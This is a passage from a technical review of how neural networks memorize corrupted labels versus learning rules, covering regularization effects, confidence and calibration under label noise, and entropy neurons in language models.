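Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, report a partial parallel in image classifiers. They trained networks on images with randomly changed labels, then built probes from the hidden layers using only the corrupted labels. In most of the networks, at least one layer had a probe that classified test images more accurately than the network itself. Copying a linear probe into the network's last layer of weights immediately improved the network's accuracy in many cases.

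So these networks, too, contain better answers than they output. But the tests used new images rather than the mislabelled training images, so they do not show that a network computes the true answer for a mislabelled example and then overrides it. The main type of probe also scored well above chance on untrained networks, so some of its accuracy must come from the images and the probe rather than from what the network learned.

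*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares language models fine-tuned on clean and on corrupted data. Wrong labels had the largest effect on the layers that carried the most information about the task, but hardly changed the order in which attention heads ranked the tokens. This fits the idea that models read clean and corrupted examples in the same way and that the wrong labels take effect afterward. However, the comparison does not measure recall of the wrong labels, and the noise was often heavy enough to damage performance on the task itself. With 40% of the labels flipped, one model's accuracy on judging whether reviews were positive fell from 94% to 58%.

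In a contrasting result, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on some mathematics benchmarks rose even when further training rewarded it at random or for wrong answers. The model had probably seen the answers to those benchmarks in its training data. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, traced the retrieval of the memorized answers to layers 18 to 20 and could strengthen or weaken it by scaling particular MLP neurons in those layers.

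That seems more localized than anything in the two-hop or addition networks, but memorized answers with a narrow trigger can still be stored across much of a network. The memorized answers here were also correct, so they did not conflict with the rule.

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) tested robustness by adding noise inside language models. The later layers partly corrected the disturbance, but less well for memorized passages than for others. This result could still be compatible with distributed storage, even though distributed storage should survive damage. Disabling a few heads removes only part of the support for a memorized answer, whereas noise can disturb all of it at once. An answer that depends on many small contributions could therefore survive the loss of a few heads but fail under noise.

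## How training creates the memorizing parts and how regularization removes them

The transformers in *Reason to Rote* learned the rule before they memorized any wrong labels. Liu and Lu found that, early in training, two-layer networks fit corrupted labels slightly faster than clean ones. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about whether rule learning or memorization comes first, while the second is about how quickly a network fits corrupted and clean labels.

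### Which labels a network fits first

Liu and Lu tracked accuracy on the clean training pairs and recall of the wrong labels from the first update. Recall rose before accuracy with every optimizer they tried, both in networks too narrow to store all the wrong labels and in wide ones. The lead was small, though larger at lower noise rates.

At this stage the network has not learned the rule, since accuracy on unseen pairs rises much later. It is memorizing the clean labels too, so the comparison is between two sets of memorized labels, only one of which follows the rule.

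Du and colleagues measured how often the network gave the true answer to a corrupted sum and how often it gave the wrong label. Accuracy against the true answers reached about 100% by step 4,000 of 12,000, then began to fall after step 5,000 as recall of the wrong labels rose. Before that fall, accuracy on the corrupted sums closely matched accuracy on unseen ones, which suggests that the wrong labels had hardly affected the network. Training on two-hop questions also produced true answers first and wrong labels later, although accuracy against the true answers never reached 100% on the corrupted questions. The researchers don't claim that this order is general, and they name grokking as a counterexample.

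The real difference between the studies is whether the network learns the rule before or after it memorizes.

| Study | First | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Lu, wide networks | Memorizes all training labels, the corrupted ones slightly ahead | Learns the rule | Keeps both |
| Doshi and colleagues, strong weight decay | Fits all training labels | Learns the rule | Drops the wrong labels |
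| *Reason to Rote* | Learns the rule | Memorizes the wrong labels | Keeps both |

### Why corrupted labels get a head start

Liu and Lu explain the early lead with gradients. In full-batch training, every update uses the whole training set, so it combines a gradient $g_c$ from the clean examples with a gradient $g_n$ from the corrupted ones. For a small step, the average fall in loss per example is proportional to

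$$s_c=\frac{g_c\cdot(g_c+g_n)}{N_c}\qquad\text{and}\qquad s_n=\frac{g_n\cdot(g_c+g_n)}{N_n}$$

where $N_c$ and $N_n$ are the numbers of clean and corrupted examples. At the start of training, Liu and Lu found that $g_c\cdot g_n$ was negative, so each group partly undid the other's progress, but both rates were positive. They argue that $N_n$ is small at low noise rates, so each corrupted example gets a stronger push.

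A small $N_n$ alone is not enough to make $s_n$ larger, because having fewer corrupted examples also shrinks $g_n$, and with it $g_n\cdot g_n$. The conflict between the groups also hurts the smaller group more per example. If individual examples have gradients of similar size, $s_n$ can be larger only if the gradients of corrupted examples reinforce one another more, or oppose one another less, than those of clean examples do. The formulas don't explain why that would happen.

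Liu and Lu also looked for the effect in a three-layer network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The last column below shows the recall we calculated for a network that has memorized nothing. We assumed that a corrupted label is never the true one, as in their arithmetic experiments, so such a network would match the wrong label by chance on a ninth of the images it misclassifies.

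| Noise rate and epoch | Clean accuracy | Recall of wrong labels | Expected without memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, epoch 1 | 2.86% | 10.87% | 10.8% |
| 5%, epoch 2 | 46.29% | 6.47% | 6.0% |
| 20%, epoch 1 | 2.89% | 10.75% | 10.8% |
| 20%, epoch 2 | 48.09% | 5.71% | 5.8% |

The last two columns agree to within half a point. The corrupted labels lead at epoch 1 only because clean accuracy after a single update is well below the 10% expected from guessing. The MNIST experiment therefore provides no evidence of early memorization. This does not affect the result on modular arithmetic, where recall rises far above the 1% expected by chance.

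Wang and colleagues, a group that includes Liu and Lu, offer an explanation for why the two kinds of label differ. Two clean pairs that share a number never have the same label, whereas random labels sometimes coincide. For a complete table, the average number of other pairs that share both a number and a label with a given example is

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}}=2\xi\left(1-\tfrac1p\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}=2\left(1-\tfrac1p\right)$$

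With $p=113$ and 30% noise, a clean example has about 0.6 such neighbours and a corrupted one has about 2.

These coincidences matter because pairs that share a number activate overlapping sets of hidden neurons, even before training. An update that raises the logit of 80 for (60, 50) also raises it for other pairs that contain 60 in the first position. That helps a neighbour whose label is also 80 and hinders all the others. When the weights are small, the loss on one example changes at a rate of roughly

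$$-\kappa(0)\,n-\bigl(\kappa(1)-\kappa(0)\bigr)\Delta$$

Here $\kappa(1)$ is the average overlap in hidden activity between two pairs that share one number, $\kappa(0)$ is the smaller overlap between pairs that share none, and $n$ is the number of examples with the same label. (Wang and colleagues write $n^2$, which belongs in the sum over all examples.) Since $n$ is about the same for both groups, the loss falls faster for the group with the larger $\Delta$.

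We estimate that, in a ReLU network trained on half of the pairs with plain gradient descent, the loss on corrupted examples at first falls about 1.3 times as fast as the loss on clean ones at 30% noise, and about 1.5 times as fast at 5%. This agrees with the small lead that Liu and Lu observed for corrupted examples, which grew at lower noise rates.

Wang and colleagues tested the explanation in several ways. During the first 100 epochs, the loss fell faster on corrupted examples than on clean ones at almost every noise rate. If group size were the cause, the loss on clean examples should have fallen faster once they were in the minority.

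They also trained a network on a multiplication table for the numbers 1 to 61, with different parts of the table labelled modulo 59, 60 and 61. Because 60 has many divisors, different products leave the same remainder more often when divided by 60. For example, 5 × 15 and 13 × 15 both leave 15. The loss fell much faster on the modulo-60 part than on the other parts.

The most informative test replaced the random labels with those of a fixed function that, like addition, gives every answer once in each row and column. The theory then predicts that the rarer labels will lead. As predicted, the function's labels led when they made up less than half of the training set, and the clean labels led when they were the minority. So wrong labels can get a head start without being random, as long as they coincide with their neighbours' labels more often than the clean labels do.

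### Reconciling the two orders

Batch size could explain part of the difference. In Du and colleagues' addition task, each update uses 2,048 of the 40,000 sums, so a given wrong label contributes to about one update in 20. Liu and Lu argue, without reporting measurements, that small batches weaken the head start, because an update that helps the network memorize one batch's wrong labels rarely helps it memorize the next batch's.

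Doshi and colleagues trained two-layer networks with batches of 8, 64 and 256 examples for about the same number of epochs. At the end of training, the networks trained with smaller batches followed the rule on more of the corrupted pairs, even without any other regularization.

The task and the architecture probably matter more. One-hot inputs don't encode that 60 and 61 are related, so memorizing is the quickest way for a two-layer network to lower its loss. The transformer's inputs are digits that recur in thousands of sums, and it can learn part of the rule, such as adding the thousands digits, long before it could memorize 40,000 separate answers. Once it follows the rule, it fits the clean labels, and most of the remaining loss comes from the corrupted ones.

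The studies also cover different stages of training. The head start appears within the first 200 updates, and such a brief lead would hardly be visible in a run of 12,000. Training the same network with both small and full batches would show how much each difference contributes, but no published study seems to have made this comparison for either task.

### How a label gets into the weights

Wang and colleagues describe how a ReLU network first memorizes its training examples. Because the starting weights are random, each input pair activates a random subset of the hidden neurons. Training then strengthens the output weights from those neurons to the pair's label and slightly weakens their weights to every other answer. In a toy network with seven neurons and $p=5$, the pair (3, 1) activates neurons 3 and 5, so training strengthens the weights from both neurons to the label 4. The network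 would memorize a wrong label in the same way.

The researchers tracked this process with a memory score, which adds up how strongly the active neurons' output weights favour each example's own label. In a run with 30% noise, the score rose quickly and then gradually fell as weight decay shrank the weights. The network's accuracy on both clean and corrupted labels also rose to a high level and then fell somewhat.

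At the start of training, each neuron is active on about half of all pairs, so it helps store many labels before it settles on a frequency. If some traces of those labels remain, they could explain the mixed neurons that Liu and Lu found by filtering.

### Why the rule still wins neurons

Wrong labels get a head start, but they push the weights in different directions, while every clean label supports the same waves. Wang and colleagues calculated the gradient for small weights, averaged over the possible choices of training pairs and wrong labels. The part that builds the rule is $(1-\xi)$ times as strong as with clean labels, where $\xi$ is the noise level, and everything else averages to zero. At 80% noise, the signal for the rule is a fifth as strong, but its direction is the same.

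The average is taken over many possible draws of the labels, but a network trains on only one fixed draw. In full-batch training, much the same error therefore recurs at every update instead of cancelling out.

Weight decay then affects which neurons grow. Suppose that a neuron's three lists contain waves of the same frequency and the same strength $a$, with phases that obey the sum rule. The equations of Wang and colleagues, including the effect of noise, then reduce to

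$$\frac{da}{dt}=(1-\xi)\,C\,a^2-\lambda a$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight decay and $C$ is a constant. The first term contains $a^2$ because the push on each list is proportional to the product of the other two. The wave grows only if it starts above the threshold

$$a>\frac{\lambda}{(1-\xi)\,C}$$

Below this threshold, weight decay shrinks the wave faster than the gradient builds it. Above it, growth speeds up as the wave gets stronger, so the first frequency to start growing quickly comes to dominate the neuron. The formula also implies that noise raises the threshold, so at 80% noise a wave would have to start five times as strong as with clean labels. This could help explain why Liu and Lu found fewer highly periodic neurons at higher noise rates, though they did not test this.

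The simplified equations predict individual neurons fairly well. In a network with 50 neurons trained on the complete clean table modulo 7, about half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency. The equations predicted the right frequency for 93% of those, compared with about 33% for random guesses among the three possible frequencies. In Wang and colleagues' full-size networks of 2,000 neurons, most neurons shrank toward zero, and the few that grew were strongly periodic.

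How strong the weight decay is determines the outcome. The researchers used GELU networks with 10% noise and 80% of the pairs in training:

| Weight decay | Clean labels | Corrupted labels | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.0005 | Fitted | Forgotten | High accuracy |
| 0.001 | Training fails | Training fails | Training fails |

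Only a tenfold difference in weight decay separates coexistence from failure. Doshi and colleagues also found that networks trained with cross-entropy reach inversion only within a narrow range of weight decay, while those trained with squared error reach it over a wider range. The two studies' weight decay values are not comparable, because Wang and colleagues used Adam here and found that AdamW needs about 1,000 times as much weight decay for a similar effect.

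### What regularization does to the neurons

Strong weight decay left few low-IPR neurons in the squaring networks of Doshi and colleagues and let the networks learn the rule from fewer training pairs. Dropout, which switches off a random share of the hidden neurons at each update, had a similar effect on the IPR histogram.

Doshi and colleagues attribute the effect of dropout to redundancy. Several neurons share each frequency, so the network can still apply the rule when a few of them are off. Dropout more easily disrupts a memorized wrong label that depends on particular neurons. But too much dropout makes the network effectively too narrow to learn the rule or memorize all the labels.

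They describe weight decay and dropout as converting memorizing neurons into generalizing ones. The histograms don't establish this, because they compare finished networks from separate runs, not individual neurons over time. Some memorizing neurons may never have formed, and others may have lost their irregular weights and kept a wave that was already there. Shrinking all of a neuron's weights by the same factor leaves its IPR unchanged, so IPR rises only if the irregular part shrinks relative to the main wave.

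BatchNorm rescales each neuron's output, then multiplies it by a learned factor. With 65% of the pairs in training, 20% noise and batches of 64, the histograms looked much the same with and without BatchNorm, and the low-IPR neurons persisted even under full inversion. But the learned factors were smaller for low-IPR neurons than for high-IPR ones, so the network weakened the memorizing neurons without removing them.

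This resembles the pruning experiments, except that training determines which neurons are suppressed. Setting all the factors to the same value would show whether the network outputs the wrong labels again. Doshi and colleagues don't report such a test, and small batches were already favouring the rule in the same runs. LayerNorm, another way of rescaling activity, also made inversion more common but did not suppress the memorizing neurons in this way.

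The amount of training data also has a large effect. With 30% noise and batches of 64, a network trained on 40% of all pairs showed coexistence, one trained on 50% showed partial inversion, and one trained on 80% showed full inversion. This held with BatchNorm, with LayerNorm and with neither.

Width works against regularization because a wider network can memorize more exceptions. Liu and Lu found that accuracy on unseen pairs is worst near the width at which a network can just fit all the wrong labels, and improves again beyond it, a pattern known as double descent. Stronger weight decay moves this low point in accuracy to wider networks. Doshi and colleagues found that a squaring network with 5,000 neurons and no weight decay never showed partial inversion, which they attribute to its greater capacity to memorize.

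### Dropping the wrong labels after learning the rule

Networks with strong weight decay still memorize the wrong labels at first. Doshi and colleagues report that these networks first reach high accuracy on both training and unseen pairs, as in ordinary grokking. They report that overall training accuracy later drops suddenly from 100% to $100(1-\xi)$ percent, while accuracy on unseen pairs stays high.

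A plausible explanation for the delay is that, before the network learns the rule, its memorizing parts lower the loss on every training pair, and the resulting gradient counteracts weight decay on their weights. Once the rule accounts for the clean pairs, the memorizing parts are useful only for the corrupted ones. Nanda and colleagues had already described a similar cleanup in a transformer trained on clean labels, where weight decay removed the memorized answers after the network had built the periodic solution.

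Even stronger weight decay adds a third stage. With a weight decay of 20, a squaring network learned the rule and ignored the wrong labels, but its accuracy on all pairs then fell to chance as its weights shrank toward zero. Doshi and colleagues call this forgetting. It did not occur with ReLU or with cross-entropy loss.

### Different results in deeper networks

The effects of dropout and BatchNorm don't carry over well to other architectures. In the one-layer transformers and three-layer ReLU networks of Doshi and colleagues, only weight decay produced full inversion. A little dropout raised the average IPR in a transformer's embedding while the network still memorized, but dropout probabilities above 0.1 did not help. The three-layer networks were even more sensitive to dropout. A probability of just 0.05 stopped them from memorizing the training set when there was at least 10% noise and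 over 30% of the pairs were in training. The researchers say they do not fully understand why.

BatchNorm produced only coexistence in the three-layer networks. Its learned factors were larger for neurons whose output weights were periodic, but they were not strongly related to how periodic the input weights were. The researchers think that these networks kept memorizing because BatchNorm failed to suppress the irregular neurons next to the input.

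On MNIST, where the useful features are not simple waves, weight decay again led a four-layer network to full inversion, but dropout lowered accuracy on both training and test images. Weight decay has the most consistent effect of the three methods, and dropout seems to work well mainly in two-layer squaring networks.

### The weight cost of memorizing

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed a general reason why weight decay favours the rule. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. Memorizing more labels requires larger weights, while the rule needs weights of about the same size however many examples it covers. Above some critical training set size, the rule becomes the more efficient solution.

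They used the theory to predict, and then confirmed, that a network that has learned the rule can go back to memorizing if it continues training on a much smaller set of examples, because storing a few answers takes smaller weights than computing the rule. They called this ungrokking. They also found that networks trained on sets near the critical size sometimes generalized late and only partly. All of these networks learned a rule from clean labels, so the experiments did not test a network that stores a rule and its exceptions together.

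The same idea extends to corrupted labels. Storing one exception lowers the loss on a single training example, while a neuron that serves the rule lowers it on all the clean ones. Increasing weight decay should therefore remove the exceptions before the rule. The networks trained by Doshi and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues follow this sequence, moving from coexistence to full inversion and then to collapse. A larger training set should also favour inversion, since each example then makes up a smaller share of the average loss.

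Later work has tested this extension only indirectly. Yufei Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, applied the idea of competing circuits to networks of different sizes. Liu and Lu found that networks trained on corrupted labels generally learned the rule sooner under stronger weight decay with AdamW and Muon, but saw no clear trend with Adam. No published study seems to have measured how much weight the rule and the exceptions each take up in the same network.

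Doshi and colleagues saw partial inversion without weight decay when the network had enough training data, which a difference in weight penalty alone can't explain. The forgetting stage is even harder to reconcile with the theory, because networks that had learned the rule seemed to collapse while memorizing ones seemed immune. Doshi and colleagues suggest that, near the periodic solution of a squaring network, the gradients shrink especially fast as the weights get smaller, so they cannot stop the weights from decaying. If so, the solution with the smaller weight penalty does not always survive training.

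## When label noise should make a network less confident

Weight decay can stop a network from recalling its wrong labels, but those labels stay in the training set and contradict the rule at every update. A network that doesn't store them can still lower its loss by hedging, or spreading some probability over other answers. Accuracy doesn't measure this hedging, because a network that always ranks the true answer first scores 100% whether it gives that answer a probability of 99% or 51%.

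### The best prediction when the noise cannot be stored

Cross-entropy loss turns the network's logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss on an example, in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to its label. The loss is 0 if that probability is 1, and 4.73 nats if the network gives equal probabilities to 113 answers.

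Suppose that the labels are redrawn at every pass through the training set, so that each pair gets its true label with probability $1-\xi$ and otherwise a random wrong one. Remembering earlier labels is then useless. If the network gives the true answer a probability of $c$ and divides the rest evenly, its average loss is

$$L(c)=-(1-\xi)\ln c-\xi\ln\frac{1-c}{p-1}$$

The slope of this curve is $-(1-\xi)/c+\xi/(1-c)$, which is zero at $c=1-\xi$. The best prediction therefore gives the correct answer probability $1-\xi$, matching how often it appears as the label, and divides $\xi$ among the other $p-1$ answers. The same holds for fixed labels if the network can't store them and has to treat all pairs alike.

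With $p=113$ and 30% noise, as in some of Liu and Lu's experiments, the true answer should get 0.7 and each wrong answer about 0.0027. This requires a logit gap of

$$\ln\frac{0.7\times112}{0.3}\approx5.57$$

The training loss is then about 2.03 nats, and no network that treats all pairs alike can do better. A network that gave the true answer 99.9% probability would have a training loss of 3.49, because its loss on each corrupted example would be 11.6 nats. On unseen pairs with clean labels, the network with 70% confidence has a loss of $-\ln0.7\approx0.36$ even though all its answers are right. At 80% noise, the best confidence is only 20% and the loss on unseen pairs is 1.61, while accuracy is still perfect.

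The result depends on redrawing which pairs are corrupted as well as their labels. If the same 30% of pairs got a new wrong label at every pass, a large enough network could learn which pairs those were. It could then put all its probability on the correct answer for each clean pair and spread it evenly over the 112 wrong answers for each corrupted pair, for a training loss of 1.42.

When all frequencies are equally represented, the cosine solution already gives every wrong answer the same score, so to hedge, the network only has to scale its logits until the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones is 5.57.

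### Storing the labels removes the reward

If the corrupted labels are fixed and the network can store them all, it can give every training label a probability close to 1, and the training loss can approach zero. Giving the true answer a probability of only 70% on a clean training pair would then add 0.36 nats to that pair's loss without lowering the loss on any other pair. Larger logits keep reducing the cross-entropy, so they grow until weight decay balances this effect or training stops.

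Many networks fall between these extremes. If a network has stored half of the wrong labels, the other half make up 15% of the training set, and all the examples it hasn't stored make up 85%. The noise rate among those examples is $0.15/0.85\approx0.18$, so the best confidence on them is about 0.82. More generally, if the network has stored a share $s$ of the wrong labels, the best confidence on the examples it hasn't stored is $(1-\xi)/(1-s\xi)$.

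| Wrong labels stored | Best confidence where nothing is stored | Logit gap | Training loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 5.57 | 2.03 | 0.36 |
| Half | 0.82 | 6.26 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| All | Approaches 1 | No limit | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0 |

The last column assumes that the network answers unseen pairs by the rule, as confidently as it answers the training pairs it hasn't stored. Training doesn't enforce this, and side effects of the stored labels could change the result.

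The middle row also assumes that the network stores only wrong labels. If it had stored half of the clean labels too, the noise rate among the remaining examples would still be 30% and the best confidence would still be 0.7. But the loss favours storing wrong labels first. At a confidence of 0.7, the loss is 5.92 nats on a corrupted example and 0.36 on a clean one, so storing a wrong label reduces the loss about 17 times as much as storing a clean one.

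The order in which a network learns the rule and the wrong labels should therefore affect how its confidence changes during training. The transformers in *Reason to Rote* learned the rule before they memorized any wrong labels. With 5% label noise, their confidence in the true answers should first level off near 95% and then rise as they memorize the wrong labels. A two-layer network that memorizes the training data before it learns the rule, and later forgets the wrong labels under strong weight decay, should become less confident as it forgets them.

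### Squared error rewards a smaller output

Doshi and colleagues train their standard networks with squared-error loss, which compares the logits to a target of 1 for the label and 0 for every other answer, without converting them to probabilities. If the network can't memorize the noisy labels, its best output for each answer is the average target, which is again the probability of that label.

With $p=97$ and $\xi=0.35$, the average target for the true answer is about 0.654, slightly above 0.65 because the random labels in these experiments are sometimes correct. Each wrong answer has an average target of 0.004. Hedging therefore shrinks the peak at the true answer from 1 to about 0.65. This lowers the squared error on the training set, summed over the answers, from 0.69 to 0.57 per example. On clean unseen pairs, it raises the error from 0 to 0.12 but leaves every answer correct.

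A squaring network can make nearly this change just by shrinking all its weights by 13%, because its output is proportional to the product of three weights. Weight decay also shrinks weights, so a low peak alone would not show that the network had responded to the noise. The right comparison is a network trained on clean labels with the same weight decay.

The published results don't show whether the peak shrinks in this way. Doshi and colleagues use their logit plots only to compare the peak at the wrong label with the peak at the true label. They don't report the average height of the peak at the true label under full inversion, compare it with $1-\xi$, or measure calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy.

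### Test loss is an ambiguous measure of confidence

In Liu and Lu's experiments, networks too small to store the noise have a higher test loss than larger ones. Liu and Lu explain that a small network often gives the true answer even on corrupted examples, so it hedges, as derived above, by lowering its confidence to match the share of labels that agree with its answers.

For the larger networks, they offer a different explanation, which is that a large network can separate the right answer from the others by a wider margin without increasing the overall size of its weights, and wider margins mean more confident predictions. Both this effect and the effect of storing the noise could be present. Comparing networks of different widths trained on clean labels would help separate the two, because clean labels don't favor less confident predictions at any width.

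The evidence for both explanations is the cross-entropy loss on unseen pairs, which Liu and Lu treat as a measure of confidence. But the loss also rises when a network is confidently wrong. Suppose one network is right on every unseen pair with a confidence of 70%. Another has almost 100% confidence in every answer but is wrong on 5% of the pairs, where it gives the true answer a probability of 0.0008. Both have a test loss of 0.36, though the first is much less confident.

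This matters most when a network is just wide enough to fit all the wrong labels, because accuracy on unseen pairs is lowest near that width. A high loss there could come entirely from errors. At 30% noise, the best hedging alone gives a test loss of about 0.36, so a loss well above that means the network makes errors or is less confident than the noise justifies.

Liu and Lu's explanation is plausible for small networks with high accuracy on unseen pairs, but the test loss doesn't establish it. A more direct test would be to report the average probability that the network assigns to its chosen answer, separately for right and wrong answers. At 30% noise, this probability should be near 0.7 on unseen pairs if the network has stored none of the wrong labels, and should rise with the share it has stored.

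### Confidence in image and text classifiers

More direct measurements exist for other tasks. *ProSelfLC* (2022) trained two image networks, one small and one large, at three rates of symmetric label noise. Before the networks fit the noise, their accuracy was much higher than their confidence on clean training images, mislabelled training images and test images. More noise made them less confident at this stage, as hedging predicts. Low confidence alone would be little evidence of hedging, because any network starts out unsure.

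*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) measured the effect in a text classifier. With clean labels, the average confidence was 6.6 points above the accuracy. With symmetric noise it fell below:

| Noise rate | Confidence minus accuracy | Change from clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −4.6 points | −11.2 |
| 20% | −12.3 points | −18.9 |
| 40% | −24.3 points | −30.9 |

The changes roughly follow the noise rate, as expected if the network were hedging. However, each noisy result comes from a single run, and after training, the program rescaled the logits to fit a held-out part of the same noisy data. This rescaling would lower the confidence even if the network had not hedged, and no run separates the two causes.

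The same experiment shows why a single calibration score can mislead. The usual score, expected calibration error, averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, regardless of its direction. The error was 7.0% with clean labels and 6.4% with 10% noise, although the classifier had changed from overconfident to underconfident.

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, found that image networks trained with cross-entropy are usually well calibrated on their own training sets at every stage of training. Networks that saw new images in every pass also stayed calibrated on test images. Networks trained repeatedly on the same 10,000 images became overconfident on test images as they fit their training sets, until their calibration error was close to their error rate. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) similarly found almost no calibration error on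 the training set once image networks had fit it.

Calibration on the training set can't show whether a network has memorized wrong labels. At 30% noise, a network that follows the rule with 70% confidence agrees with 70% of its training labels, so it is calibrated. A network that has memorized every label with nearly 100% confidence is calibrated too. The two networks differ on unseen pairs with clean labels, where the first is underconfident by 30 percentage points and the second, if it shows coexistence, is confident and right.

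Carrell and colleagues also found that the difference in calibration error between training and test data is usually no larger than the difference in error rate. The ideal hedging network reaches this limit. Its error rate falls from 30% on the noisy training labels to 0% on clean unseen pairs, while its calibration error rises from 0 to 30 points. Their experiments did not add label noise, though, so this extends their result beyond the setting they tested.

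### Reproducing the noise instead of hedging

A network that has stored its wrong labels can also reflect the noise by making errors at the same rate on test data. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained an image network to tell animals from objects after labelling 30% of the cats as objects. The network fit every training label and then classified roughly 30% of the test cats as objects, while making few such errors on other animals. Its answers for cats resembled random draws from the noisy labels, whereas the best classifier would have called every cat an animal.

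Nakkiran and Bansal looked at the chosen answers but not the probabilities. If such a network is also nearly certain of its answers, as the networks of Carrell and colleagues became, it is overconfident by about 30 points on cats, while a hedging network would be underconfident by the same amount.

They conjecture that when a network fits its training set, its predictions on unseen inputs reproduce the label noise within any grouping of the inputs that the same kind of network could learn from clean labels. In modular addition, the pairs can be grouped by their true answer, so with 10% noise the conjecture predicts about 90% accuracy on unseen pairs. Wang and colleagues' networks scored either 0% or almost 100% at this noise rate, depending on the weight decay. Doshi and colleagues' coexistence network was trained with 35% noise, for which the conjecture predicts about 65% accuracy, but it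 scored nearly 100%.

The coexistence results therefore contradict the conjecture, unless modular addition is not "natural" data. The conjecture covers only natural data, but Nakkiran and Bansal do not define the term. The 0% result may not contradict the conjecture, because a network without weight decay might fail to learn the rule even from clean labels.

Their proof for a simpler method, the nearest-neighbour classifier, suggests why arithmetic differs. This classifier copies the label of the most similar training example. Most neighbours of a cat image are other cats, so copying reproduces the label noise among cats. In modular addition, pairs that share one number never have the same true answer, so copying would almost always be wrong, even without noise.

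Theoretical predictions for noisy data also vary. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, randomly chosen networks that fit noisy labels do worse than the best classifier but better than chance. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) shows that label noise can do lasting harm in a simplified linear model with only slightly more capacity than it needs. This result agrees with the double descent that Liu and Lu observed.

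Regularization affects the image results much as it does the arithmetic ones. When Nakkiran and Bansal regularized a classifier of handwritten digits so that it no longer fit the noise, it made fewer noisy predictions on both training and test images, a pattern that full inversion also fits.

When a network reproduces the label noise, comparing several networks can still recover the uncertainty. Kaplun, Malach and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Distillation*, trained image networks with 20% of the labels in some classes changed. A single network repeated the noise on test images, but combining the predictions of ten networks almost eliminated it. Nakkiran and Bansal had found preliminary evidence that retrained networks give each possible label for an image about as often as the noisy data would. If so, disagreement between networks reflects the label noise even if each network is confident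 in its answer.

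## Whether any unit lowers confidence

Several parts of a network could produce hedging in its output. In language models, researchers have found individual neurons that lower confidence while hardly changing which answer ranks first. If training on wrong labels also produced such neurons, the network would contain a third kind of part, besides those that compute the rule and those that memorize the wrong labels.

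### Entropy neurons

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied these neurons, called entropy neurons, in the last MLP layer of models from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA2 7B. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is 0 if one answer has all the probability and 4.73 nats if 113 answers share it equally.

An entropy neuron works through the last two steps of a transformer. LayerNorm first centres the list of numbers for the current token and divides it by its standard deviation. The unembedding then turns the list into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 Small, the list has 768 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, but about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional space have almost no effect on any logit. Stolfo and colleagues call these directions an effective null space.

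A neuron that writes along one of these directions barely changes the logits directly. But it makes the list longer, so LayerNorm divides everything else in the list by a larger number. If the rest of the list has length $r$ and the neuron adds a length $a$ at right angles to it, the logits shrink by a factor of about

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+a^2}}$$

Shrinking all the logits by the same factor lowers confidence and keeps their order. Suppose a network gives the right answer modulo 113 a probability of 99.9%, when 70% would match the noise. Its logit gap has to fall from 11.6 to 5.57, so the neuron would have to add a length about 1.8 times that of everything else in the list.

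### The ablation test

Earlier researchers had discovered entropy neurons in GPT-2 models, where these neurons have unusually large output weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so these neurons presumably do something useful, even though their direct effect on the logits is small. To measure how much of a neuron's effect passes through LayerNorm, Stolfo and colleagues compared two ablations:

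1. They replaced the neuron's activation with its average over a sample of text and measured how much the loss changed. This is the total effect.
2. They did the same but kept LayerNorm's divisor at its original value. This is the direct effect.

The share of a neuron's effect that depends on LayerNorm is one minus the ratio of its direct effect to its total effect. On 25,600 tokens of web text, the two effects were about equal for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but the direct effect was much smaller than the total for six entropy neurons. The LayerNorm-dependent share was around 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

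The strongest of the six neurons is most active when a passage repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of text followed by an exact copy. During the copy, the model can predict each token by looking back, so it becomes very confident. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average over the first 100 tokens, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. With repeated phrases from ordinary text, entropy fell by up to 20%.

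The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right and greatly reduces it when the model is confidently wrong. Its activation depends on attention heads that detect repetition. Disabling the most important of these heads lowered the activation from about 9 to about 4. The neuron therefore responds to a particular situation in which the model tends to be too confident, rather than lowering confidence by a fixed amount on every prediction.

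### Token-frequency neurons

When a language model's prediction of the next token is uncertain, it can rely on how common each token is overall. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that move the output toward or away from these overall frequencies by changing each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. The test for these neurons is like the one for entropy neurons, except that the second ablation holds fixed the part of the logits that tracks token frequency.

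One such neuron in Pythia 410M lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. This brings the output closer to the overall token frequencies, because the model would otherwise overpredict common tokens. On ordinary text, the neuron lowers the model's confidence. On repeated passages, however, preventing the neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average increased the entropy of the output, so there the neuron had been making the model more confident.

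### What later work confirmed and revised

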